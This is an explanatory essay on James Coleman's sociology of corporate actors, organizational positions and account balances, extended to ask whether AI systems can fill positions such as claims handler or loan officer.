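# James Coleman's Corporate Actors and the Filling of Their Positions by Machines

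## Coleman's corporate actors and the asymmetric society

James S. Coleman (1926–1995) was an American sociologist. He spent some twenty years arguing that in modern life, organizations such as firms, trade unions and government agencies have become actors in their own right alongside human beings, and that power has been moving from human beings to them. He called these organizations corporate actors and the result an asymmetric society. He also held that a modern organization consists of positions, which people fill for a time and then leave. This part of his theory is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because it raises the question of whether the next holder of a position has to be a person.

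### Life and works

Coleman trained as a chemical engineer at Purdue University and worked for Eastman Kodak before he turned to sociology. He took his doctorate at Columbia University in 1955 under Paul Lazarsfeld, who had done much to make sociology quantitative, and taught at Johns Hopkins University and then, from 1973, at the University of Chicago. The American public knew him mainly for *Equality of Educational Opportunity* (1966), usually called the Coleman Report. This study of some 650,000 pupils traced differences in their achievement much more to family background and classmates than to school buildings or curricula. Researchers still argue over its methods. The worry behind his later theory is already visible in the report: a family seems to do things for a child that a purpose-built organization has trouble doing.

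Coleman's first book on the theory of corporate actors was *Power and the structure of society* (Coleman, 1973), a 112-page volume of his Fels Lectures on public policy analysis. Its copyright date is 1974, the year many later writers give. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1973) thought that the four essays "do not make a substantial book" and described Coleman's problem as one of minnows who want some control over whales. The most concrete remedy the reviewer could find was a voucher scheme for public schools.

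Coleman treated the book as the first step towards a theory of a social structure that he thought most of his colleagues did not see. The second was *The Asymmetric Society* (1982), five lectures from Syracuse University, each ending with a dialogue in which he raised objections to his own argument and answered them. *Foundations of social theory* (1990) set out the full system, with one of its five parts on corporate action, another on modern society, and the last ten chapters on the mathematics. In *The Rational Reconstruction of Society*, his 1992 presidential address to the American Sociological Association, he concluded that the older social order, which rested on the family, was disappearing, and that sociologists ought to help design whatever took its place.

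Lazega (2004), in *Racionalidad, disciplina social y estructura*, writes that *Foundations* was meant to supply a sociology that could protect individual rights against great organizational machines, though he admits to caricaturing a little. On his reading, Coleman also wanted to achieve this protection without strengthening the state. That condition makes the task much harder, but it follows from the theory. The state is itself a very large corporate actor, so a citizen who calls on it for help against a company may end up facing another large corporate actor.

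### Natural persons and corporate actors

The law has long used the term natural person for a human being, to distinguish people from the organizations it also treats as persons, and Coleman kept the term. A corporate actor is an organization that holds rights and resources and acts in its own name. "Corporate" here has its old sense of forming a body, and covers much more than business. The publisher's description of Coleman (1982) lists governments, business corporations, trade unions and associations. Crowds, markets and social classes are not corporate actors, because they cannot sign contracts or be sued. A rough test, which is not Coleman's, is whether an entity can still owe money after everyone who belonged to it when it borrowed has left or died.

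Coleman also gave a more abstract definition of the organization, built up from the individual. On this account, a human being contains two selves, an object self that has interests and an acting self that serves them. Economists would call these a principal and an agent. *Coleman on the elementary actor* (2012), an essay on this part of the theory, quotes the next step: "A minimal corporate actor is created when principal and agent are two different persons." Suppose a woman owns a shop and serves behind the counter. She is both principal and agent, and her customers deal with her. If she hires a man to run the shop for her, she remains the principal but he becomes the agent, and customers now deal with the shop, which is distinct from both of them. A large company has the same structure, with thousands of shareholders as principals and thousands of employees as agents.

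The same essay calls Coleman's theory of human action "remarkably sketchy", suited to mathematical modeling and emptied of everything concrete and historical. This seems right, and Coleman accepted that limitation knowingly. Because his definition of an actor required so little, a ministry or an oil company could count as one on much the same terms as a human being. Readers who think that acting requires beliefs, feelings or a life story will find this definition too weak, but his account of power requires only that organizations control resources and use them in pursuit of something.

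Corporate actors get their rights and resources mostly from natural persons, usually with their consent. Lazega lists this among the ideas that Coleman added to rational choice theory, which holds that people choose whatever best serves their interests. A person can do better by giving up control over a resource, over his own actions, or even over a right, and hierarchies grow out of such transfers. An employee gives up control over eight hours of the day because the wage is worth more to her than the hours. A small investor gives up real control over his savings because a company can earn more with them than he can. On Coleman's account, then, persons can lose power through a long series of sensible bargains, without conquest or fraud.

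### How organizations became persons in law

Coleman told the history of the corporate actor as the history of a legal invention, starting in the Middle Ages. Medieval law had rules for particular men, such as a lord, a tenant or a debtor, but chartered towns were harder to fit in. An English borough with a royal charter might hold land, run a court and owe the king a fixed sum every year. The king still expected his money after the burgesses who had agreed to the sum were all dead, and it was unclear who then owed it. Lawyers gradually decided that the borough owed it, and that the borough was distinct from the people who lived there.

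The Church had the same difficulty with its monasteries and cathedral chapters, and produced the more famous formula. Innocent IV, a trained canon lawyer who became pope in 1243, described such a body as a *persona ficta*, a fictitious person. From the start, this new kind of person differed from the old in more than size. It could hold rights much as a man could, owning property and going to court through a representative, but it could not be excommunicated, the heaviest penalty of the age, because it had no soul to exclude from the sacraments.

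The chartered trading companies put the fictitious person to commercial use. The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, came to raise its capital from subscribers, many of whom had no intention of joining its voyages. A subscriber who wanted his money back could sell his share to someone else, and the company would continue. Unlike a borough, which consisted of the people who lived in it, a trading company could consist of investors who were strangers to one another and hired men who owned none of it. It still needed the sovereign's permission to exist, and its charter specified its purpose.

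Legislatures removed most of that restraint in the nineteenth century. Under the general incorporation laws of Britain and the American states, founders no longer needed a special grant. They could form a corporation for almost any lawful purpose by filing papers, and investors increasingly had limited liability, meaning they could lose only what they had put in. The English legal historian F. W. Maitland wrote in 1900 that corporate groups had multiplied far faster than natural persons over the previous fifty years. Coleman, writing some seventy years later, extended an observation that lawyers had made well before most sociologists took it up.

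### From the household to the designed organization

Besides the legal history, Coleman described what the new organizations displaced in society. He distinguished two ways in which people come to live and work together. Primordial organization grows out of birth and kinship, as in the family, the clan or the village of related households. Nobody designs it, and people belong to it before they have any say. Constructed organization is set up for a purpose, as in a factory, a school district or an insurance company. For most of history, primordial organization did nearly all the work of society. Coleman thought that constructed organization now did most of it, and that the change was still under way.

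Coleman's favored evidence came from American farming. By the figures he used, 84 percent of the US labor force worked in agriculture in 1810. On a family farm, the household was also where people worked, cared for young children, taught them a trade and were supported in old age. Parents had a material interest in how their children turned out, because the children would soon work beside them and would later have to feed them. By the time Coleman gave his presidential address, the agricultural share had fallen below 3 percent. Nearly all the rest of the labor force worked in organizations that had been set up for the purpose and had no particular stake in their workers' children.

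The figure is good evidence of how far work moved out of the household, but weaker evidence about power, because it measures where people worked and not who gave the orders there. Many of the people who worked American land in 1810 were enslaved, and the plantations they worked on were family-based organizations only for the owners' families. Coleman's contrast describes the free farm household well, but it probably makes the primordial order as a whole look better than it was.

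### Three kinds of relation

Once a society contains both natural persons and corporate actors, three kinds of relation are possible. A person can deal with another person, such as a friend, a spouse or a self-employed plumber. A person can deal with a corporate actor, as an employee, customer, taxpayer, patient or defendant. And corporate actors can deal with one another, as when a manufacturer buys steel from a supplier or a union bargains with an employers' association. Two people or two companies may be unevenly matched, but they are still the same kind of actor. The asymmetry in Coleman's title is between a person and a corporate actor, and he thought that relations of this kind had come to fill a large part of ordinary life.

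The most obvious inequality between a corporate actor and a person is size. If a clerk resigns from a company with 10,000 employees, the company loses one ten-thousandth of its workforce and is barely affected, while she loses her entire wage.

The two sides also have unequal information. An insurer has settled many thousands of claims and wrote both the policy and the claim form, while the claimant may file only one claim in her life. Coleman emphasized how much of the setting the organization controls, from the advertising that attracts customers to the files it keeps on them afterwards.

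The company and the clerk also differ in their alternatives. The company that lost its clerk has a pile of applications, while the clerk may have two or three other employers within reach of her home. If she finds a new job, it will very likely be with another corporate actor, so she can change organizations much more easily than she can stop dealing with them altogether.

In Coleman's view, modern society is peculiar because the stronger party is a different kind of entity from the weaker one. He could grant the objection that unequal power is not new, and that the gap between serfs and lords, or mill hands and mill owners, was at least as wide as the gap between a bank and its customer. But a lord was a person like his serfs. He grew old, needed food and sleep, and could feel shame, and when he died his heir might be a fool or a kinder man. A corporation has no lifespan or body, and it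 can grow to a size that no individual could match.

The asymmetry is also a matter of degree, and in a few cases the natural person has more power than the corporate actor. An incorporated corner shop with one owner is a corporate actor, but it may have much less power than a rich landlord who is a natural person. Employees can also form a union, so that a single relation between two corporate actors replaces many unequal dealings with the firm, although each employee then also has a relation with the union, which is far bigger than she is. The dictionary entry *asymmetric society* gives the claim in its usual short form, that the imbalance grows as corporate actors grow and power gradually passes to them from individuals. A few counterexamples would not refute this claim, because it describes a trend.

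Court records offer one outside check on the trend. The legal scholar Marc Galanter, in remarks reported by the University at Buffalo School of Law, said that in about 40 percent of federal civil cases in 1970, a natural person was suing an artificial one, such as a corporation. By the time he spoke, the share had reached 60 percent. He connected the rise with changes in everyday dealings, as supermarkets replace family groceries and then face national chains themselves. The increase fits Coleman's thesis, but federal courts hear only a small part of American civil litigation, and new legal rights to sue, such as over discrimination at work, would raise the share even if people dealt with organizations no more often. The rise is also ambiguous as evidence of asymmetry, because an individual who sues a corporation meets it in court as a formal equal.

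### What persons gained and what they lost

Coleman thought people had gained as well as lost from the rise of corporate actors. According to the publisher's description of his book, the modern corporate actor has given natural persons a freedom their forefathers never knew, but has also placed many of them in impersonal and often inhuman bureaucracies.

This freedom exists because each organization involves only a small part of a person's life. A villager or guild member belonged to one closed community, which had a say in his work, his worship and very possibly his marriage. If he fell out with it, he fell out with everyone he knew. A modern employee sells certain hours and skills to her employer, banks with one company, rents from another, and sends her children to a school unconnected to her job. She can leave any one of these and keep the rest. Her employer usually has no interest in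 whom she marries, which is a great benefit to anyone the village would have treated badly.

The losses have the same source, since an organization that wants only part of a person has no reason to care about the rest, as a claimant with an unusual problem soon finds out. Children perhaps lose the most, because they have few services to sell and need someone to care about them as whole people. Coleman's 1982 lectures covered child rearing, along with the flow of information and who bears the risks when an organization's actions harm people's health or livelihoods. He thought that society could restrain corporate actors by reallocating their rights, which had originally come from natural persons.

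The freedom he described is largely a freedom to leave, and leaving shifts very little power. When the clerk resigns, she regains control of her own time, but the company keeps its capital, its files and the position she held, which it can refill the following week.

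## How an organization made of positions works

The company can refill the clerk's position because she only occupied it. Coleman defines a position by its duties, its rights and its relations to other positions. The occupant performs the duties and exercises the rights for a time. When she leaves, those rights, such as the authority to approve payments, remain with the position.

### Why organizations need positions

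In *Authority*, a lecture to German sociologists, Coleman (1981) explained positions as a solution to a problem of delegation. By his definition, authority comes from the subordinate. An employee gives up control over her working hours, and whoever receives that control has authority over her. The owner of a small shop can give orders himself, but a corporation has no body and cannot, so it must pass the authority on to a manager, along with the budget and equipment he needs.

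A company attaches authority and a budget to a position rather than to the manager who holds it. If it gave them to him personally, they would become his property, and he could sell them or take them to a competitor. The manager gets a usage right, which lets him decide how to use the resources, but no benefit right, which would entitle him to the gains from them. According to Coleman, people did not arrive at this device easily, but once they had it, organizations grew in number and variety.

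Public office in seventeenth-century France worked on the opposite principle. A judge in one of the royal courts had usually bought his office from the crown or the previous holder, and he could sell it again. From 1604 he could also leave it to his heirs if he paid an annual fee called the *paulette*. The king needed the money, but he gave up much of his control over who sat in his courts, and he had to repay the holder of any post he abolished. A modern employer who closes a department may owe severance pay, but the employees cannot sell their jobs.

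Feudal lordship raised a similar difficulty because it was a chain of personal bonds. Coleman pointed out that a lord had no direct authority over his vassal's vassals. A count's knights had sworn their service to the count, so the king could not command them directly if the count turned against him. Coleman also gave an example of an organization that rested on one person, the following of Sabbatai Zvi, a Jewish mystic from Smyrna whom many people in the seventeenth century took for the Messiah. Zvi converted to Islam at the height of his appeal. His followers had put themselves under him and not under an office, so they could not simply appoint a replacement.

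### Building the structure

In his 1992 address and in the chapter of *Foundations* on the corporate actor, Coleman described how an organization builds such a structure. It creates positions, assigns rights to them, links them to one another and engages occupants.

Suppose an insurer sets up a claims department. It first creates ten positions: eight claims handlers, a supervisor and an auditor. Then it gives each position its rights. A handler may read a customer's file and settle claims of up to $5,000, the supervisor may approve larger sums, and the auditor may inspect anyone's files but cannot pay out anything. Next the insurer links the positions by deciding which claims go to the supervisor and how many closed files go to the auditor. It advertises the jobs last. The department can exist on paper before anyone works there, and a new handler can start on Monday without negotiating terms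 with the other nine people.

Coleman came to this way of thinking partly through simulation games of the kind schools use. Before anyone plays, the designer of such a game sets the roles, what each role permits, and how one player's actions affect the others. Unlike a position in an organization, a role in a game also supplies the player's goal. A claims handler has goals of her own, such as paying her rent and getting home by six, so the insurer has to give her a reason to pursue its goals instead. Coleman therefore thought that any explanation of an organization had to cover where its positions came from, how people come to want them, and how the system of incentives keeps going.

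Relations between positions also differ from those between friends or neighbors. Two neighbors who lend each other tools both gain, so they keep doing it without anyone's help. A claims handler gains nothing from the auditor who reads her files, and he would have no interest in them if the insurer did not pay him. Somebody outside the relation has to construct it. *Coleman’s house-of-cards theory of structures*, an essay on this part of *Foundations*, quotes Coleman's view that in a designed organization "each relation is viable only through its connections to other relations".

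The essay's own example of a house of cards is a small restaurant where regular customers tip too much and get a free dessert on their birthdays. This seems a poor fit, because both sides gain from the arrangement and no outsider set it up. The essay is more convincing when it argues, against Coleman, that a structure can have stable effects of its own even though it depends on the behavior of individuals. For example, someone who knows the $5,000 limit can predict a lot about what will happen to a claim without knowing who is handling it.

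### Disputes between positions and disputes with occupants

The distinction between a position and its occupant also determines who counts as a party to a dispute. Suppose the insurer's claims and sales divisions disagree over which should pay for fraud checks. Neither division owns anything. The insurer gave each its budget and rights and can take them back, so the head of the company can end the dispute by reassigning them. No court would hear the case, because both divisions are part of the same legal party.

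If a handler says the insurer owes her for overtime, she and the insurer are two separate parties. Unlike a division, she has rights that the insurer did not give her and cannot withdraw. She can sue, call in a union or leave. She and her supervisor may have a dispute of this kind and a dispute between positions in the same afternoon. If he tells her she has filed a claim in the wrong category, the disagreement is between two positions, and the insurer's rules settle it. But she answers as an independent actor with a contract when he tells her to work on Saturday without pay.

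Corporate law complicates this slightly because legal persons can own other legal persons, as Geser (2002) notes in *Organizations as Social Actors*. If the insurer turned its claims division into a separate company, the quarrel over fraud checks would become, at least formally, a dispute between two corporate actors, but the parent company could usually still settle it by giving orders to both.

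### Account balances and global viability

Such an organization lasts only if the people in it have reason to stay. In *The Vision of Foundations of Social Theory*, Coleman listed the viability of organizations among the matters his theory had to deal with, and he approached it through what he called account balances. A party's account balance in a relation is what it gains minus what it gives. If the balance is negative, the party will leave.

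Suppose ten people work together without an organization, and each deals separately with the other nine. They form 45 pairs, and both members of every pair must come out ahead, so the arrangement needs 90 positive balances. In general, *n* independent actors need *n*(*n* − 1). If the same ten people work in a formal organization, each only has to gain from his dealings with the organization as a whole, and the organization only has to gain from all ten taken together. This requires 11 positive balances, or *n* + 1 in general. Coleman called this condition global viability.

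Suppose a handler in the claims department values her wage at 100 and the time and effort she gives at 85. Her balance with the insurer is then plus 15. The auditor's visits subtract another 5 in time and irritation. If she and the auditor were independent, she would end their relation at once, but she stays because she is still 10 ahead overall. The auditor brings in no premiums, so his salary taken alone looks like a loss to the insurer. The insurer can bear that loss as long as it gains overall from the department.

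The drop from 90 to 11 combines two changes, though Coleman does not divide it this way. First, the organization takes its place at the center, so each of the ten people deals with one party instead of nine. Each of those ten relations still has two sides, so the number falls to 20. Second, the organization adds up its own gains and losses across the ten relations and requires only that the total be positive, which reduces the number to 11. The second change is what lets the insurer employ an auditor.

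The figure of 90 is also a worst case. Ten independent craftsmen who pass a piece of work down a line have only nine relations and 18 balances, so a formal organization would save them seven balances instead of 79. For two people, an organization raises the number of balances from two to three. The advantage Coleman described is largest when many people have to work with many others, and it then grows quickly with the number of people. If a hundred people all work with one another, they need 9,900 balances without an organization and 101 with one.

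Coleman also argued that an organization's rules and incentives can make people depend on one another in one-sided ways that exchange between two parties could not produce. Few people would agree to be inspected by someone who gave them nothing in return. Organizations contain many such relations, which last because a third party pays both people.

### What the occupants' own interests cost

Under global viability, no single relation has to be worthwhile on its own, so a wasteful one can survive for years. The occupants also keep their own interests after agreeing to serve the organization's. Coleman thought this conflict probably caused more of the trouble in bureaucracies than anything else. He blamed it for idling, theft and officials who ignore the public, and also for bureaucrats' excessive attention to rules. A supervisor can easily see and punish a broken rule, but finds it much harder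 to see and reward progress towards the organization's goal.

The usual remedy is to watch people, which Coleman called forward policing. A supervisor checks what his subordinates do, and someone else has to check the supervisor. The house-of-cards essay adds that organizations get some of this watching without arranging it, because colleagues notice bad behavior and object to it out of envy, loyalty or a sense of fairness.

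Coleman was more interested in arrangements that reduce the need for watching. His favorite was at Honda, where by his account each department could reject faulty parts from the department before it, and a department's pay depended on whether the next one accepted its work. He called this backward policing because it starts from the finished product and works back. Some relations inside the company again had to pass a test of their own, and each department had its own reasons to inspect what it received and take care over what it passed on. Coleman credited this rule with the high quality of Honda's cars. He gave no figures for the comparison, and one rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the mechanism is plausible.

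Franchising goes further in the same direction. By Coleman's count, a hamburger chain that puts a salaried manager in each of ten restaurants needs 11 balances. If it instead sells franchises to ten local owners and insists on gaining from each, it needs 20. The chain accepts more conditions so that it can supervise less, since an owner who idles loses his own money. Franchisors still send inspectors, because an owner who skimps on hygiene keeps the savings while the other restaurants share the damage to the chain's name. Coleman therefore overstated the case when he described franchises as wholly self-policing.

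A third approach is to make the subordinate share the organization's goals, through company songs, social events and rivalry with a competitor. Coleman called a subordinate who fully shares them an affine agent. His example was a campaign volunteer who wants no reward except the candidate's victory. Such people save an organization a great deal in wages and supervision, but they are hard to find for jobs like the night shift in a claims department.

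### What machine occupants change

Coleman did not apply his count to machines, so what follows is an inference from his theory. Suppose a machine can occupy a position, although he wrote in 1981 that corporate actors must act through natural persons. Suppose also that the machine has no interests of its own. It then neither gains nor loses by working for the insurer, so it has no account balance and needs no incentive to stay. The insurer must still satisfy whoever supplies the machine. With *h* human occupants and *s* outside suppliers of machines, the organization needs *h* + *s* + 1 positive balances.

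Suppose the insurer keeps the claims department's supervisor, auditor and one handler, and fills the other seven handlers' positions with AI systems from a single vendor. It then needs three balances for the people, one for the vendor and one for itself. The total falls from 11 to 5, although the department still has ten positions, with the same duties and links between them.

| Arrangement | Formula | Balances | Origin of the count |
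|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent people, each dealing with all the others | *n*(*n* − 1) | 90 | Coleman |
| Ten people and a center that must gain from each of them | 2*n* | 20 | Derived here |
| Formal organization with ten human occupants | *n* + 1 | 11 | Coleman |
| Three humans, and seven machines from seven vendors | *h* + *s* + 1 | 11 | Derived here |
| Three humans, and seven machines from one vendor | *h* + *s* + 1 | 5 | Derived here |
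| Ten machines from one vendor | *h* + *s* + 1 | 2 | Derived here |

If the seven machines come from seven different vendors, the insurer has replaced seven employees with seven companies and has as many parties to satisfy as before. Automation alone therefore does not reduce the number of parties. The reduction depends on one vendor supplying machines for many positions, and it equals the number of machines minus the number of vendors. An insurer that built and ran the machines itself would have only four balances, although few insurers could do that.

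The formula leaves out the insurer's other suppliers, such as its landlord and electricity company, but this does not favor machines. Those suppliers were also there, and also had to gain from the relation, when all ten occupants were human, so they appear on both sides of the comparison and do not affect the difference. A supplier that arrives only because of the machines, such as a separate firm that hosts them, belongs in *s* along with the vendor.

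The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the machine has no interests. A campaign volunteer works without pay, but he still has to be counted, because he gains a better chance that his candidate will win and will leave if he stops believing in the candidate. An organization staffed by ten volunteers therefore still needs 11 balances. A machine without interests has no cause that it could stop believing in, and is closer to the player in Coleman's simulation games, whose goal comes with the role.

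If the assumption holds, filling positions with machines also avoids the trade-off of franchising. The hamburger chain reduced its supervision by accepting more parties who had to gain. The insurer with seven machines has fewer such parties and seven fewer occupants who might idle or steal. It still has to check the machines' work, since an occupant can make mistakes without a motive. It also loses the colleagues who monitored one another without extra pay.

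The change also affects disputes. The insurer used to have ten contracts with natural persons, any of whom could take it to court over pay or dismissal. Now it has three, plus a supply contract with another corporate actor. If it reassigns a machine from motor claims to house claims, no second party in the department can object, and the matter is internal, like a dispute between two divisions. If the machine performs badly, the insurer's complaint is against the vendor.

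The number of parties who must agree falls further when many organizations make the same change. If a thousand insurers have identical departments staffed entirely by people, the parties are 10,000 employees and 1,000 insurers, or 11,000 in total. If all the insurers make the same change and use the same vendor, the parties are 3,000 employees, 1,000 insurers and one vendor, or 4,001 in total. The vendor's own employees must also agree to work for it, but only once, however many customers it has.

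### The number of parties and their importance

These figures count the parties that an organization has to satisfy, but they don't measure how much each party matters, which depends on what it controls and how badly the others want it. When a human handler left the original department, one of ten positions was empty. If the vendor withdraws, seven positions will be empty. The three remaining people may then have little to do, because the insurer designed their positions to work with the other seven. In this respect, the department with five balances is more fragile than the one with 11.

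Geser argues that organizations of any size are vulnerable because they depend on a constant supply of particular inputs, and that fairly simple acts such as strikes and boycotts can hurt them badly. Seven human handlers could have stopped most of the department's work by striking, but all seven would have had to agree, and each would have lost wages during the strike. The vendor can stop the same work with one decision. It would lose a customer by doing so, which is a deterrent, but a weak one if it has a thousand others.

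The effect of the vendor's exit also depends on how quickly the insurer can replace the vendor. If another vendor's system could take over the files tomorrow, the first vendor would have roughly as little leverage as a single clerk in a town full of applicants. But if the insurer needed six months to rebuild the links between positions, the vendor could probably raise its price a lot before the insurer left. Geser observes that organizations often change direction more slowly than people do because they have to restructure and reassign staff, so slow replacement may well be common.

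Account balances also record only whether a party stays or leaves, but employees can refuse an instruction without leaving. Coleman insisted that a subordinate always chooses whether to obey, even under a despot, because he alone has direct control over his own actions. If the insurer tells its claims department to turn down valid claims, any of eight human handlers may refuse or quietly tell the auditor. After the change, only one human handler is left who could do either. Unless the vendor has built some kind of refusal into its machines, those in the other seven positions will carry out the instruction, and the vendor may never learn of it.

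## Whether a machine can occupy a position

The smaller count of account balances for a department run by machines depends on treating machines as occupants of positions, which Coleman may never have done. His 1992 address describes persons as temporary occupants, which leaves room for occupants of another kind but goes no further. Some readers credit him with foreseeing that machines would hold positions, but supporting that claim would take an explicit passage, most likely from *The Asymmetric Society* or from the chapters of *Foundations* on corporate action and natural persons. No confirmed quotation of that kind is available, so the extension to machines counts as an inference from his theory.

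### What Coleman's wording allows

Coleman's wording elsewhere supports both answers. In 1981 he wrote that corporate actors have to act through natural persons, and in the opening chapter of *Foundations* he again assumed that "persons" come to occupy an organization's positions. But when he derived the corporate actor from a principal and an agent, he then loosened the condition that both must be human. In the passage that *Coleman on the elementary actor* quotes, either may itself be a corporate actor. For example, a hospital that hires a law firm to collect its debts has given part of its work to an agent that is not a human being. The law firm still has lawyers in it, so the passage shows only that the immediate agent need not be human.

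Coleman also used the board game Diplomacy, whose players represent the European powers of 1914, as an example of an analysis whose smallest units are nations. He described his theory as one about "abstract rational actors" and left it to research to find out how well real people match them. Such a theory does not in itself exclude machines as actors, provided that they choose among actions in roughly the right way.

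Other writers took this step more openly. In *The Infrastructure of Modernity*, first presented at a conference in 1986, the sociologist Calhoun argued that automation changes society by "replacing the human component in many organizational links". By links he meant the flow of orders, materials and information between departments. In Coleman's terms, these are relations between positions, so a machine can take over a link while people still hold the positions at both ends. Calhoun also suggested that a corporation is a kind of social automaton, because the people working in it already serve as intermediaries in a process that seems to run by itself.

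Kuipers's *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012) defines a corporate entity as a legal construct "constituted out of other intelligent agents". Its definition of an agent, taken from a standard AI textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including software, so a corporation could have machines as members. But Kuipers also thought that most of a corporation's knowledge was in the minds and skills of its human members, and much of that knowledge concerns how people do things in that company. A machine might therefore meet the definition of a member long before it knew enough to do the job.

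### Tool, occupant and supervisor

Many machines in organizations are only tools. A clerk who looks up an applicant's credit score uses software much as her predecessor used a ledger, and she still makes the decision. A machine occupies a position when it performs the duties and exercises the rights of that position, so that no person decides the individual case. It becomes a supervisor when its position also carries authority over other occupants, as when software assigns files to clerks, times their work and reports the slow ones.

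Job titles are a poor guide to whether a machine occupies a position. Suppose a bank's software recommends a decision on every application, and a clerk has to approve each one. If she handles 160 files in an eight-hour day, she has three minutes for each, though a careful reading might take twenty. The organization chart lists her as the occupant, but the machine does most of an occupant's work. It would help to know how often she departs from its recommendation and what happens to her when she does.

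The car plant in Wayne, Michigan, that Calhoun described had machines in two of these roles. Every chassis started down the line with a computerized card that matched it to a dealer's order. The computer then gave each worker or robot instructions on which parts to add, what color to paint the car and what trim to fit, and it ordered more parts as the line used them up. The robots took over tasks that people had done, and the computer gave instructions that a foreman might once have given, in the same way to people and robots.

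Coleman's theory can accommodate a machine supervisor as well as a machine clerk, even though he held that authority comes from the subordinate. An employee gives that authority to the company, not to a particular supervisor, so on this logic the company can replace her supervisor with a machine without asking for her consent again. She may still mind a great deal, because she has lost somebody she could persuade. A machine that directs other machines has no authority in Coleman's sense, because those machines never had control over their own actions to give up.

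### A loan officer's position

Whether a machine can occupy a position depends heavily on the kind of machine. For example, a bank creates the position of loan officer for small businesses. Whoever holds it must collect documents, check the applicant's income, reach a decision and explain it. The position carries the right to open credit files, lend up to $50,000 of the bank's money, and make exceptions to the bank's guidelines if the reasons are recorded in the file. A roofer applies for $30,000 to buy a van. The guideline is a minimum credit score of 620, and his is 612 because he missed two payments while off work with a broken leg.

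A clerk in this position asks him about the missed payments, looks at the hospital bill and lends him the money as an exception. She could also have turned him down to save herself the paperwork, or because her last exception went badly and she did not want to explain another to the auditor.

A scoring formula adds up points for a loan applicant's income, years in business and past payments. His total is 612, which is below the cutoff, so he gets no loan. People at the bank chose the weights and the cutoff long before he applied, so they exercised the discretion once, for every applicant. Calling the formula an occupant is a little odd, because the bank has turned the position's discretion into a rule and left only some clerical duties for anyone to perform.

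The bank could instead use an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks of several steps and has some choice in how it does them. The agent finds that both missed payments fall within the same eleven weeks and writes to the roofer to ask why. It checks the hospital bill against his bank statements and sends him an offer. Its instructions require it to take account of temporary hardship but do not define how long temporary hardship can last. The agent, rather than a person at the bank, decides that in the roofer's case.

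| Question | Clerk | Scoring formula | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs the duties? | The clerk | The formula for the decision, staff or other software for the rest | The agent, for nearly all of them |
| Who exercises discretion? | The clerk, case by case | Whoever chose the weights and the cutoff | The agent, within its instructions |
| Who exercises the position's rights? | The clerk, while she has the job | The bank, through a fixed rule | The agent, while the bank leaves its access in place |
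| Whom can the bank sanction? | The clerk | The staff who designed the formula | The staff who instructed the agent, or its vendor |

The third row is less of an obstacle to machines than it first appears. The $50,000 limit belongs to the position, so the clerk does not own it any more than an agent that merely uses it. She does have rights that the agent lacks, such as the right to her wages. Those rights matter a great deal to her, but they never came from the position and are not what makes her a loan officer.

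The clerk and the agent differ more in how the bank can sanction them. The bank can threaten to withhold the clerk's bonus if too many of her loans default, and the threat influences her before the bank does anything, because she wants the money. The bank can rewrite the agent's instructions, lower its limit or replace it, but these measures repair or remove the machine rather than deter it. The bank could also write into the instructions that the agent will lose its access if defaults exceed 3 percent. That sentence might well change the agent's decisions, but it would be hard to tell whether it had worked as a threat or as one more instruction to be careful.

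The agent therefore does most of what an occupant has to do, and the main thing it lacks is a stake in the outcome. This may be an advantage for the bank, but it makes the agent hard to fit into Coleman's theory, because he explained organizations through people who have something to gain or lose.

### Why Coleman's explanations begin with persons

Coleman thought that social science should explain what whole social systems do through the actions of their parts. He illustrated this with Max Weber's thesis that Protestantism, particularly Calvinism, encouraged the growth of capitalism. At the level of whole societies, the thesis links a society's religion to its economy. Coleman broke this link into three steps. Religious doctrine gives believers certain values, the values change how they work and do business, and their combined behavior produces a capitalist economy.

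Coleman thought Weber had almost nothing to offer on the last step. Many diligent people do not make up a capitalist economy unless something brings them together as employers and workers whose actions fit. In Coleman's view, Weber lacked an account of positions and incentives, which Coleman required in any explanation of an organization.

His comparison with a simulation game makes the same division. The rules create each player's situation and combine the players' moves into a result, but the game needs players to make those moves. The players bring what Coleman called a "principle of action", which he thought could hardly be anything but purposive. In most of *Foundations*, "purposive" means only that people act for reasons. In the mathematical part, it means that each actor picks the action with the highest utility, or value to that actor. Coleman deliberately kept this component simple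 because he wanted to reserve the theory's limited complexity for the rules.

Coleman's individualism allowed an economist to end an explanation at firms and households if that was enough for the purpose. He considered an explanation deep enough when it showed where someone could intervene to change what the system does. He still regarded the individual as the natural stopping point for social science. In *The Vision of Foundations of Social Theory*, he connected this choice with his hope that the theory would help people design institutions, a hope that makes little sense unless people can act on purpose.

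He also had a moral reason. He complained that theories that start from social norms treat a human being as a socialized component of the system, who either conforms or deviates. Such theories offer no standpoint from which to judge the system, so Germany under Hitler looks no different from Switzerland. Coleman did not apply this complaint to machines, but the description he rejected as false of human beings fits a machine occupant rather well. A loan agent that does whatever its instructions require is very nearly a socialized component. A bank full of such agents might be easier to explain from its rules alone than any bank Coleman knew, and hardly anyone inside it could judge those rules.

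The anthropologist Hanson drew a more radical conclusion from a case study of automation in the legal profession. He argued that the spread of AI makes it unworkable to treat the human individual as the ultimate unit of social action, and that agency should extend beyond the individual. Coleman could have partly agreed. If changing a lawyer's software alters the advice clients receive more than changing the lawyer would, an explanation should include the software by Coleman's practical test. But this would not show that the software has purposes, and Coleman's theory requires a source of purposes.

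### Where an AI agent's purpose comes from

One possibility is that the AI agent supplies a principle of action itself. Coleman's formal requirement is minimal. A loan agent that ranks the possible decisions and picks the top one behaves much like his utility maximizer. Human beings meet the requirement imperfectly, so a machine does not have to be perfectly consistent to do as well as they do. Coleman cited an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Far more people chose the same program when told it was certain to save 200 people than when told that 400 would die.

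Comparing two machines would show whether the occupant of a position adds anything to the rules. The bank might give the same 1,000 applications and instructions to agents from two vendors, and find that one refuses 300 applicants and the other 380. At least 80 applicants would then get different answers under identical rules. If two clerks had produced those figures, people would call one lenient and the other strict. Something in the machines would affect the bank's lending, even if nobody at the bank or either vendor had chosen it.

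However, Coleman also described elementary actors as simplified human individuals who experience satisfaction and act because they expect more of it. Nobody has shown that an AI agent experiences satisfaction when a loan turns out well. A machine that chooses consistently enough to pass the mathematical test in *Foundations* may therefore not fit this description from the same book.

The way developers train many AI agents does not close the gap. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the system's attempts at a task and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Engineers call the score a reward, but the name does not show that the agent wants it. Coleman objected that psychological theories that rely on reward are partly circular, because they define reward by its effect on behavior and then use it to explain that behavior.

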